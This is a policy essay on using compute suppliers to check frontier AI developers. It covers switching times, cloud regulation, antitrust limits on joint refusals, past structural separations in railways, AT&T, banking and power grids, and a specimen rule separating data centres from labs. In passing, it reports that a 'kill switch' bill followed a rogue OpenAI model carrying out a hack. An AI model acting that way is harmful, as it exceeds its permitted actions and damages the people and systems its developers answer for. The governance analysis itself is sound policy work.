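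Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in August 2026 that competition among model developers already looked healthy. He was more worried that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Some concentration among suppliers is useful for dividing authority over AI, because a developer refused by one supplier has fewer others to turn to.

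### How quickly a developer could replace a supplier

A small job, such as running one copy of an existing model, could move to another supplier within days, but replacing a large share of a frontier lab's compute would take far longer.

OpenAI's growth gives a rough upper limit on how quickly a lab could replace lost compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, an average of about 113,000 a month. If Anthropic had lost a third of its compute at the end of 2025, replacing those roughly 400,000 H100 equivalents at OpenAI's pace would have taken three and a half months, even if every new chip had gone towards filling the gap. OpenAI had also arranged much of its growth well in advance, whereas a lab that lost a supplier without warning would not have replacement chips already on order.

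The fastest alternative is to take over machines that somebody else is already running. Epoch AI finds that organisations other than the leading labs use a large part of the world's AI compute, so a rich developer could try to outbid them. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, but only because SpaceX had chips to spare. Most big data centres have tenants with long contracts, who would have to agree to leave. Waiting for new buildings would likely take more than a year.

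Software limits the choice further. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. A developer that uses Nvidia chips can move between Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave without rewriting much code. One that has adapted its software to TPUs or Trainium has fewer suppliers to choose from, unless, like Anthropic, it already works with several kinds of chip.

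A refusal by a large supplier could therefore delay a frontier training run by several months, perhaps more than a year. That would give directors, officials or journalists time to find out what the developer was planning. A refusal would do much less to prevent misuse of a finished model.

These delays may grow. Epoch AI expects that the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for a refused developer to buy from other suppliers. But the labs may also rent less of their compute, which would make a supplier's refusal less effective. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

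### What cloud regulators are trying to do

Regulators in Britain and the European Union want to make it easier for customers to switch cloud companies. Two common obstacles are egress fees, which a customer pays to move its data out of a cloud, and services that work badly with those of other companies.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched providers each year. It ended on 31 July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status, for companies with entrenched market power, would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers and competitors.

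On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open the two cloud investigations for the time being, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains. It chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. It also accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and on making their services work with others, Tech Policy Press reports. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the aim was to make the markets "competitive and resilient", according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

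The EU has gone further, opening three investigations in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between many businesses and their customers. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers, and the third concerns whether the Act suits cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that, in its preliminary view, their clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the Act's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A separate law, the EU Data Act, already gives most cloud customers the right to leave on two months' notice, and is due to ban switching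 charges from January 2027.

All these measures would help customers leave a supplier, but divided authority needs suppliers that are willing to turn customers away. Easier switching helps indirectly, because a supplier whose machines suit many customers can replace a developer it refuses, and so loses less revenue. But it also makes the refusal less effective, because the developer can move to another supplier more easily.

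Regulation could even discourage suppliers from refusing to serve a lab, because European competition law can treat a dominant company's refusal to supply a rival as an abuse of its position. If a cloud company with its own models cut off another lab, it might have to show that it was protecting the public rather than its own products.

### Why suppliers cannot simply agree to refuse together

If the three suppliers in the example always made the same decision, all three would refuse together 80 percent of the time, and the developer would gain nothing by trying more than one. They could do this by agreeing to turn away any customer that one of them had refused, but such an agreement would probably be illegal in the United States.

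American law generally lets a company choose its customers, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with somebody. Courts condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1985 the Supreme Court indicated that a boycott is most likely to be illegal per se when the companies behind it have market power or control something that a competitor needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control much of the compute that labs need, and all three compete with those labs.

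Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In the 1930s a group of American dressmakers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941 and held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying was too. A group of engineers later banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Court rejected that argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

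Felstead was writing about developers that agree to stop building more capable models, but his reasoning also applies to suppliers. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement, while companies that formally agree to pause run a high risk. The risk is in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings would trigger a pause. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. He also notes that the features that make a pact effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, would also prove in court that it existed.

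Suppliers probably have more freedom to exchange facts. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell one another about builders who were ordering more cement than their contracts required, because each maker could still decide for itself whether to deliver. Compute suppliers might similarly warn one another about a customer that had lied about a job. Confidentiality promises to customers could prevent this, and a supplier would need good legal advice before trying it.

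### The request for an exemption

The same law became an issue for the leading labs in 2026, when they began to discuss slowing down together. In July, Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

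Almost immediately, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The consumers want triple damages, arguing that a slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' models (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Google and SpaceX also rent compute to Anthropic, so discussions of pace among these companies are partly between a developer and its suppliers.

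AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Congress was more open to the idea, at least for a while. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

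Critics of the large technology companies agreed with the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have often used safety as cover for agreements that harm competition. Many preferred government guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. But a letter would only partly reassure suppliers, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

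An antitrust exemption for suppliers would be riskier than one for developers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft could lawfully agree to cut off a lab, they could do it because the lab was dangerous or because it was competing successfully with them. The threat of a cutoff might be enough to pressure the lab, as with SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

### What a common duty to refuse would change

A law could require every supplier to refuse the same kinds of job, such as unlicensed training runs. Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. This reasoning should also apply to suppliers.

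A legal duty would also make it harder for a refused developer to find another supplier. If it raised each supplier's refusal rate from 80 to 95 percent, all three suppliers in the example would refuse 86 percent of the time instead of 51 percent. At 99 percent each, all three would refuse 97 percent of the time. A supplier that obeyed would no longer expect to lose the order to a competitor, because the competitor would be breaking the law by taking it. These gains depend on the law covering every supplier that could do the job, including small clouds and foreign ones, because one large data centre that the law did not cover could undo most of them.

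Improper purposes are hard to define in a fixed rule, so for these the law could instead make one supplier's refusal binding on the others until an outside body had reviewed it. In the example, an improper order would then succeed only if the first supplier consented, which happens 20 percent of the time. But the first supplier's mistaken refusals would also bind the others, blocking one proper order in 20 instead of one in 8,000. A supplier with its own lab could also use a refusal to delay a rival, so the review would have to be quick.

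Neither version of the duty would affect the suppliers' investments or contracts. A supplier would still decide, at least at first, whether a suspicious job met the legal test for refusal, and any stake it held in the developer could sway that decision.

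## Structural separation in railways, telephones, banking and energy

A law could remove a supplier's stake instead of trying to outweigh it. Structural separation bans one company from owning two specified stages of an industry, so a company that owns both must sell one. Governments have mostly used it to protect businesses that depended on a railway, telephone network or bank that also competed with them.

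As with Nvidia's bid for Arm, the usual worry was that the owner would refuse too often rather than too rarely. Both problems arise because a company is supposed to decide impartially but profits from one outcome. The older cases show how hard companies will work to keep that profit after a law forbids it.

### From separate accounts to a ban on common ownership

*Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution*, by Nillesen and Pollitt (2008), describes the main ways to separate an electricity network from the business of generating or selling power. The same forms of separation exist in other industries.

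| Form of separation | What the owner must do | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Publish audited accounts for each business | Management, staff and all profits |
| Functional separation | Give each business its own management, staff and information | Ownership and all profits |
| Separate legal company | Put one business in a company with its own board | The shares and all profits |
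| Independent operator | Let an outside body run the assets | The assets and the income from them |
| Ban on common ownership | Sell one of the businesses | At most a small stake |

Separate accounts only help outsiders see whether one business is subsidising the other. Functional separation and a separate legal company can stop managers from passing instructions and secrets between the businesses, but the same shareholders still gain or lose from every decision. In the earlier example, a refusal cost the part-owner $17.5 billion, and moving data centres into a subsidiary would not reduce that loss.

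An independent operator would decide whether to refuse, although the owner would still lose money from a refusal. A ban on common ownership, by contrast, removes the loss on the shares but not the loss of the customer's business.

### Railways that owned coal mines

Khan, who later chaired the FTC, recounts in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that six railway companies owned 90 percent of America's anthracite, a hard coal, by 1900. Independent mines needed the railways to reach their customers, but the railways often gave them too few wagons and gave their own coal better access to markets.

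Congress responded with the "commodities clause" of the Hepburn Act of 1906. The clause barred railways from carrying goods across state lines that they had produced, owned in whole or in part, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in. It exempted timber, and goods the railway needed for its own use. An early draft also covered pipelines, but oil and gas companies persuaded Congress to limit the clause to railways.

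The government argued that the clause applied whenever a railway held any shares in the company that produced the goods. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court held instead that owning shares in a genuine coal company did not give a railway a legal interest in that company's coal. A railway could even mine coal itself, provided it sold the coal in good faith before carrying it. The Court preferred this narrow reading partly because the government's version raised serious constitutional questions, and partly because one house of Congress had rejected an amendment that expressly covered shareholdings. The newspaper report *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market from Their Own Coal Mines* ran under a headline saying that the ruling "Opens a Big Hole in the Law".

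Two years later the Court ruled that a railway broke the law if it used its shares in a coal company to run that company as one of its own departments. According to another newspaper report, *Out of Coal Trade*, officials predicted that the ruling would finally separate the railways from the coal business.

The Lackawanna railway had set up a coal company with largely the same shareholders and officers, and sold it the coal at the mine. The railway's vice president was also the coal company's president. In *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the two companies were not dealing at arm's length. It objected to the combination of shared managers and a restrictive contract, not to the common shareholders alone. In 1920 the Court ordered a railway and a coal company under one holding company to separate, but it relied on antitrust law to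 fill the gap in the clause.

The gap remained for other industries. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railway did not break the law by carrying goods for subsidiaries of United States Steel merely because United States Steel owned all the shares of both. The government asked the Court to overrule this decision in *United States v. South Buffalo Railway Co.* (1948), a case about a railway that carried Bethlehem Steel's products and was almost entirely owned by Bethlehem. The Court refused, holding that the clause applied only if the parent company controlled the railway so closely that the two were really one.

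The railways therefore kept much of what the clause was meant to take away. The ban on "any interest" had become a test of how managers behaved, which is much harder to enforce. Khan notes that railways continued to dominate the coal industry, though some observers blamed J.P. Morgan and other banks that controlled interests in both industries.

### The break-up of AT&T

In the 1970s AT&T ran most of America's local telephone service, as well as a long-distance network and a large equipment maker, Western Electric. Rival long-distance companies could reach their customers only through AT&T's local lines. The Justice Department sued in 1974, accusing AT&T of refusing to connect competitors and giving them inferior maintenance.

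The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already tried functional separation on telephone companies that wanted to sell data processing. Its 1971 rules, known as "maximum separation", required a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The telephone company could not promote the subsidiary's services or lend it its name. (AT&T was not allowed into the business at all, under a settlement from 1956.)

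The FCC soon had trouble telling the two businesses apart, because some services both processed data and transmitted it. In 1980 it distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced" services such as email, and limited the separation rule to AT&T and GTE. In 1986 it decided that requiring separate subsidiaries was too inefficient, and replaced the requirement with accounting rules and a duty to give competitors equal access. An appeals court twice found that the FCC had not properly explained this change.

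The Justice Department wanted more than a ban on discrimination by AT&T, arguing that a ban would not work while the company still had a reason to discriminate. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. These firms could not offer long-distance calls, make telephone equipment or sell information services, and they had to give every long-distance company the same quality of connection at the same price.

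The regional firms mostly fought these limits openly, in court and in Congress. Judge Harold Greene supervised the settlement for twelve years and repeatedly had to decide whether the market had changed enough to justify relaxing it. An appeals court set aside his ban on information services in 1990. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the settlement and let the regional firms offer long-distance service with the FCC's approval.

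The separation did much of what the government wanted while it lasted. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s, though new technology and other regulation also helped its competitors. The industry then consolidated again, and in 2005 SBC, one of the regional firms, bought AT&T and took its name.

### Banks and other businesses

The separation of banking from commerce is the closest parallel to a compute supplier with a stake in a developer. A bank that owned a copper company might refuse loans to the company's competitors, but it might also lend too freely to the company itself. Banks are useful partly because they turn down bad borrowers, and sharing an owner with a borrower gives a bank a reason not to. When Walmart tried to set up a bank in 2005, critics worried that the retailer would press the bank to ignore credit problems.

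The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 generally stops a company that controls a bank from also owning other kinds of business. A company has control if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. Since 1970, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has also been able to decide that an investor with a smaller stake has control if it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. A bank's parent company can still hold up to 5 percent of the voting shares of almost any business.

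In 2020 the Federal Reserve explained how it would judge controlling influence, based on business dealings as well as shares. It presumes that an investor with 5 percent of a bank's votes has control if business between the two accounts for at least 10 percent of the bank's revenue or expenses. If the investor has 15 percent of the votes, that threshold falls to 2 percent. Owning a third of a bank's total equity also creates a presumption of control, even if many of the shares have no votes.

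Companies found several ways around the Act. It originally covered only groups that owned two or more banks, so by 1970 the six largest American banks had each formed a holding company that owned just one. After Congress closed that gap, some companies bought "nonbank banks", which avoided the legal definition of a bank by taking deposits or making business loans but not both. Congress stopped new ones in 1987. Walmart's application used an exemption for industrial loan companies, a type of lender that can hold insured deposits. Walmart withdrew the application in 2007 after opposition from banks, unions and members of Congress.

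Starting in the late 1990s, Congress and the Federal Reserve created the largest exception by letting some banking groups trade physical goods. By 2013, large banks were storing aluminium and running power stations. Several sold these businesses after press reports and a Senate investigation.

The rule has still lasted about seventy years, and Khan finds that it is the only separation she studied that has not been abolished. But Mehrsa Baradaran, a law professor whom Khan cites, has argued that letting commercial companies own banks could make the banking system more diverse and secure.

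### European power grids

A power company that also owns the high-voltage grid can delay connecting rival power stations and put off building new lines that would bring in cheaper electricity from elsewhere. In 2007 the European Commission proposed to make such companies sell their grids or hand them to an independent operator. France, Germany and several other countries objected, so the 2009 law offered three options.

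Under the strictest option, ownership unbundling, nobody who controls an electricity supplier may control a grid or vote its shares. A second option lets the supplier keep ownership of the grid, but an independent system operator runs it and plans its expansion, and the supplier pays for approved investments.

The third option, the independent transmission operator, was the compromise. The grid company stays in the same corporate group but has its own staff, assets and brand, and a compliance officer who reports to the regulator. Most of its senior managers must not have worked for the rest of the group in the three years before their appointment, and they cannot return to it for four years after leaving. France's grid company stayed with its parent, the power company EDF, on these terms.

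The rules themselves let companies keep a financial interest in both businesses. Even under ownership unbundling, a supplier can hold a minority stake in a grid if the stake carries no votes and no say over directors. A government can own both a grid and a power company if different public bodies control them. These conditions limit who can direct the grid, but the owner keeps its financial interest, as a holder of non-voting shares in a lab would.

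Most EU countries have chosen full ownership separation for electricity transmission. Nillesen and Pollitt (2019), in *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks*, describe an emerging consensus that either the grid or its operation should be independent. For the local networks that bring power to homes, EU law requires only a legally separate company with some functional separation, and smaller networks can be exempt.

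### What separation gained and cost

New Zealand went further with its local networks in a 1998 law that forced companies to choose between owning power lines and selling or generating electricity. The law limited overlapping ownership or control to 10 percent, and investors in one kind of business could together hold no more than 20 percent of the other.

In a 2008 study, Nillesen and Pollitt used records from 28 network companies between 1995 and 2007 to estimate how operating costs changed after the law, allowing for each network's size, its power cuts and the general trend over time. Separation was associated with a one-off fall in operating costs of about 17 percent. The average customer also lost power for 136 minutes a year afterwards, down from 191. They could not rule out other explanations, such as the growing threat of price regulation.

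They estimated the one-off cost of separation at NZ$237 per customer, or about NZ$267 million for the whole industry, by scaling up the accounts of three large companies. Their figures allow a rough comparison with the savings. The networks delivered about 30 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007, and operating costs after the law averaged about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or NZ$485 million a year. If costs would otherwise have been a fifth higher, separation saved nearly NZ$100 million a year and paid for itself in under three years.

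This calculation covers only the networks, however, and customers saw little of the money. Network companies' profit margins rose because New Zealand had no specialist regulator to make them cut their charges. Competition to sell electricity also disappointed. Within a year of the law, the number of retailers fell from 36 to 11, as generators bought most of the retail businesses that the network companies had to sell. The last large independent retailer left in 2001, after a dry winter drained the hydroelectric lakes and wholesale prices rose as much as fourfold. The law had separated selling electricity from delivering it, but the sellers then merged with the generators. The government later repealed the law.

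The same two researchers were more sceptical in 2019, after also studying the Netherlands, which had forced a similar separation. They compared the years before and after 2009 and found no statistically significant change in retail competition, profit margins or power cuts. Splitting the companies cost about €70 per customer, and lower credit ratings added about €2 a year. The study had few years of data and no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

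Nillesen and Pollitt also reviewed 23 papers on separating local networks. Of the 20 that considered costs, 16 had findings against separation and two had findings in favour. On competition, three were in favour, five against and four inconclusive. These results call for some caution because Denmark's energy industry association paid for this work while the Danish government was considering forced separation, but many of the underlying papers are independent of the association.

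Some evidence does suggest that integration protects a company from competition. In Britain, seven of fourteen regional electricity companies separated voluntarily. Davies and Waddams Price, whose results the 2008 study summarises, found that the companies that stayed integrated lost customers more slowly. In any one year, their local market shares averaged over 8 percent higher than those of the separated companies.

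These studies are better evidence about the costs of separation than about its value as a check on power, because none of them measured whether a separated company became more willing to refuse a former partner.

### Khan's argument and the economists' reply

Khan argues that governments should consider reviving structural separation for dominant online platforms, such as Amazon's marketplace, that compete with the businesses that rely on them. She would apply it only where a platform controls an important route to customers and is likely to keep that position.

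In her account, the older separations were meant to do more than lower prices. They also removed conflicts of interest and stopped companies from using protected profits to take over new markets. Lawmakers wanted to protect essential services from failures elsewhere in a group, and to keep a few owners from controlling what the public could watch or read. They feared that concentrated economic power would become political power. A ban was also easier to administer than a rule about behaviour. The FCC said that subtle forms of favouritism by telephone companies were "numerous and difficult to detect", and that even the victims might not know about them.

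The political aim comes closest to the purpose of dividing authority. Khan draws on the republican tradition in philosophy, which holds that people are not free if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a government does not have to wait for an abuse before separating two businesses.

Khan is doubtful about the usual alternative to separation, a promise of good behaviour. Regulators have to monitor the company, which can break the promise or keep to its letter while defeating its purpose. The cable company Comcast broke the conditions that regulators had set for its merger with the broadcaster NBC, and paid $800,000. A promise may also block useful conduct or become outdated.

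Many economists reply that separation destroys useful coordination. A single company can plan a network together with the services that use it, share staff and computer systems, and borrow more cheaply. *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots* argues that calls for reform generally do not fully account for the benefits of the practices they criticize.

Separation can even raise prices, through what economists call double marginalisation. Suppose a service costs nothing to produce, and customers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for every $1 on the price. A single company with a monopoly would charge $50, sell 50 units and make $2,500. If a separate network and retailer each had a monopoly, the network would charge the retailer $50 and the retailer would add $25. Customers would then buy only 25 units at $75, and the two companies would make $1,875 between them, so both customers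 and companies would be worse off.

Nillesen and Pollitt thought this a poor description of electricity networks, which can charge a fixed fee and keep the price of each unit close to its cost. A long supply contract for compute could do the same. The loss of joint engineering and planning is probably the better objection to separation, because it is harder to avoid by contract.

Khan accepts that bans are crude and catch some harmless arrangements, and that separation would not fix every problem with a dominant company. When a fault at Amazon's cloud business took Netflix and Reddit offline for several hours, the problem was that so many companies relied on one supplier, and selling off Amazon's shops would not have changed that.

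Most of the separations she describes came with a duty to serve every customer on equal terms. This duty suited independent coal mines and long-distance companies, but a similar one could stop a compute supplier from refusing a dangerous customer unless the law made an exception.

### What made a separation last

A separation is easier to enforce if outsiders can tell which side of the line a business is on. Taking deposits is visibly different from selling groceries, and a high-voltage grid from a power station. The FCC's line between communication and data processing, however, was out of date within a decade because technology was merging the two. Even in banking, where the line was clearer, Congress had to amend the law repeatedly as companies found institutions that behaved like banks but did not meet the legal definition.

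Someone must also be able to detect breaches. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's books and loans, and companies must report large shareholdings in banks. Judge Greene had a narrower job, but the telephone companies' competitors quickly told him about violations. The railway clause had no comparable supervisor, so the government had to sue and prove how two sets of managers had dealt with each other, often years after they made the arrangement.

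Limits on partial stakes mattered as much as either of these. The words "any interest, direct or indirect" sounded stricter than anything in the banking law, but they named no percentage and did not mention shares, and less than three years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court ruled that they did not cover shareholdings. A judge would find it much harder to narrow a limit of 5 or 25 percent in this way. But investors can stop just below a numerical limit, as many investors in American banks do by buying 24.9 percent or less. The controlling influence test lets the Federal Reserve find that such an investor controls the bank anyway, but only if it is willing to challenge the investor.

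## A separation rule for AI compute

Academics, campaigners and at least one member of Congress want to separate cloud computing from AI models by law. Most of them are trying to give smaller companies cheaper and fairer access to compute. That aim leads to rules that make suppliers serve everyone, but dividing authority over AI requires suppliers that can refuse a dangerous customer.

### Proposals for separating clouds from models

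In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, so that cloud companies become something like electricity utilities. They would leave chips and data centres together for now, because common ownership of both may bring benefits. They prefer separation to a rule against favouritism because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, not how it treats each customer.

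Sitaraman called separation "very clean and administrable" at a January 2024 event recorded in the FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, complained there that new chip designers need more cloud companies to sell to, while the few existing cloud companies are making their own chips. Both were talking mainly about competition.

Heim and colleagues came closer to the aim of dividing authority. They warned that a supplier and a developer in the same firm, or in a close partnership, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that ensure "sufficient independence" between suppliers and customers, though they did not say how much independence would be sufficient. A supplier that broke the rules could lose its operating licence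 or its access to advanced chips.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a sample bill that would bar companies that rent out computing infrastructure from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models. The ban would take effect twelve months after the bill became law. Control would begin at 25 percent of a company's stock, profits or board seats. Access to commercially sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions would count as a beneficial interest, even without shares. The separated companies could not share directors, employees or contractors.

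The 25 percent test would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which is about 27 percent, but not Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic. Amazon would stay below the threshold even if it converted all its notes, which would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. The beneficial interest test might still cover Amazon, which can see Anthropic's prices and terms on its marketplace.

Parts of Ramzanali's plan would make a cloud supplier a weaker check on its customers. The bill forbids cloud companies to discriminate between similar customers, which could make them wary of refusing one. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but would drop a proposed duty to report large training runs. He also exempts companies that use only their own data centres, and acknowledges that this leaves firms such as Meta integrated.

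The closest thing to a separation bill in Congress is a framework from Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat who represents most of Seattle. Her plan, set out in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and could not hold cross-equity stakes or share directors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Asked in an interview on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose one business and sell the other, Jayapal said it would, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

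Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but dividing authority over AI requires suppliers to keep some of that control. Her framework would provide a separate check by letting federal inspectors order a company to shut a system down. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

Campaign groups have proposed separating the industry at other points. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* recommends that the dominant companies sell their cloud businesses, which would then have to serve all customers on fair terms. One option in AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* is to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. *AI Neutrality* (2026) and Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026)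 cover the next stage of the industry, where application makers buy access to models. Both propose rules against discrimination rather than a break-up.

Other plans would check AI companies' power without separating chips, cloud and labs. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors unveiled it in July after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

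| Proposal | Main measure | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Separate clouds from models and applications | Access and innovation, with some concern about political power |
| Ramzanali | The same, with a duty to treat customers equally | Prices, access and national security |
| Open Markets Institute | Sell cloud businesses and regulate them as utilities | Access and reliability |
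| Jayapal's framework | Charters, separation and shutdown orders | Access and checks on power |
| House bill | Emergency shutdown orders | Check on dangerous models |
| Senate draft | Power to block unsafe models | Check on dangerous models |
| Heim and colleagues | Independence between suppliers and customers | Check on developers |

A shutdown order and a separation rule could support each other. If a developer runs its own machines, the government has to rely on the developer to obey. An independent supplier could carry out the order even if the developer refused.

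### A specimen rule

The following rule is an original illustration. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and a legislature could choose different numbers.

| Part | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Companies whose data centres together hold AI compute equal to at least 60,000 H100 chips |
| Developers covered | Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Ownership | No company or person may control both a supplier and a developer |
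| Stakes | A supplier may own at most 1 percent of a developer, counting non-voting shares, convertible notes and warrants, and may take no share of its revenue |
| Customers | After five years, no developer may provide more than 20 percent of a supplier's revenue |
| Refusal | A supplier must refuse in the circumstances listed below |
| Service | In all other cases, a supplier must treat developers alike |

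The two thresholds correspond to the same size of training run. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would occupy around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Each of the five leading labs was using at least ten times that much compute at the end of 2025. The rule would therefore cover them and their main suppliers, but few universities or ordinary businesses.

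The rule separates ownership of data centres from ownership of models. Separating chips from data centres instead would force Google to sell its TPU design business, but the people who can switch off a Gemini training run would still work for the lab's owner. Because the rule leaves out chip makers, Nvidia could keep its shares in both CoreWeave and the labs, and could press CoreWeave not to refuse service to a lab in which Nvidia had invested. The AI Now Institute's proposed ban on such investments would prevent this.

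The cap on stakes is stricter than the 5 percent that American law lets a bank's parent company hold in an ordinary business. In the earlier example of a developer worth $965 billion, a refusal cost an unconnected supplier $3 billion. A 5 percent stake would add $4.8 billion to that cost, while a 1 percent stake would add just under $1 billion.

The limit on revenue is meant to let a supplier survive a refusal. The small cloud company in the earlier example went bankrupt after a refusal, but it could have lost a customer worth 20 percent of its revenue and still paid its creditors.

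A supplier would have to refuse compute if:

- the developer had no licence for a training run that required one, or had used more compute than the licence allowed;
- the developer had lied about a large job or would not let an inspector check it;
- a court or regulator had found that a deployed model was causing serious harm; or
- another supplier had refused the same job on one of these grounds, and no tribunal had overturned the refusal.

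Heim and colleagues suggested halting training runs that exceed their approvals and models that are causing harm, and allowing appeals. The United States does not license training runs, so Congress would have to create the licences. The supplier's duty would override any notice period in its contracts, including the 90 days that SpaceX must give Anthropic. A tribunal would review each refusal within 14 days.

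A supplier can identify all of these circumstances without guessing an executive's motives, which makes the duty easier to enforce. But an executive with a valid licence and a convincing false story could avoid triggering any of them. The rule would therefore also let a supplier pause a job for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion without owing damages, although this is the part of the rule most open to abuse.

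### What each company would have to sell

The table assumes that each company keeps its data centres and gives up its lab. It values Anthropic shares at their offer price and OpenAI shares at the company's $852 billion valuation.

| Company | What it would sell | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, and about $136 billion of Anthropic shares | Google would license Gemini for its own products |
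| Microsoft | About $220 billion of OpenAI shares, and its MAI lab if its models pass the threshold | Microsoft would give up its share of OpenAI's revenue and its right to run the models independently |
| Amazon | About $150 billion of Anthropic shares, its unconverted notes, and its Nova lab if its models pass the threshold | Amazon could hold only about $8.5 billion of OpenAI shares, not the $50 billion it planned to buy |
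| SpaceX | xAI | SpaceX would rent much less compute to Anthropic |

Google DeepMind would get the separate legal structure that its founders once sought. Its head and the head of Google's data centres would no longer have the same boss. But Google has built Gemini into search and many other products, so the two companies would need a long and complicated contract, which would create a new dependence.

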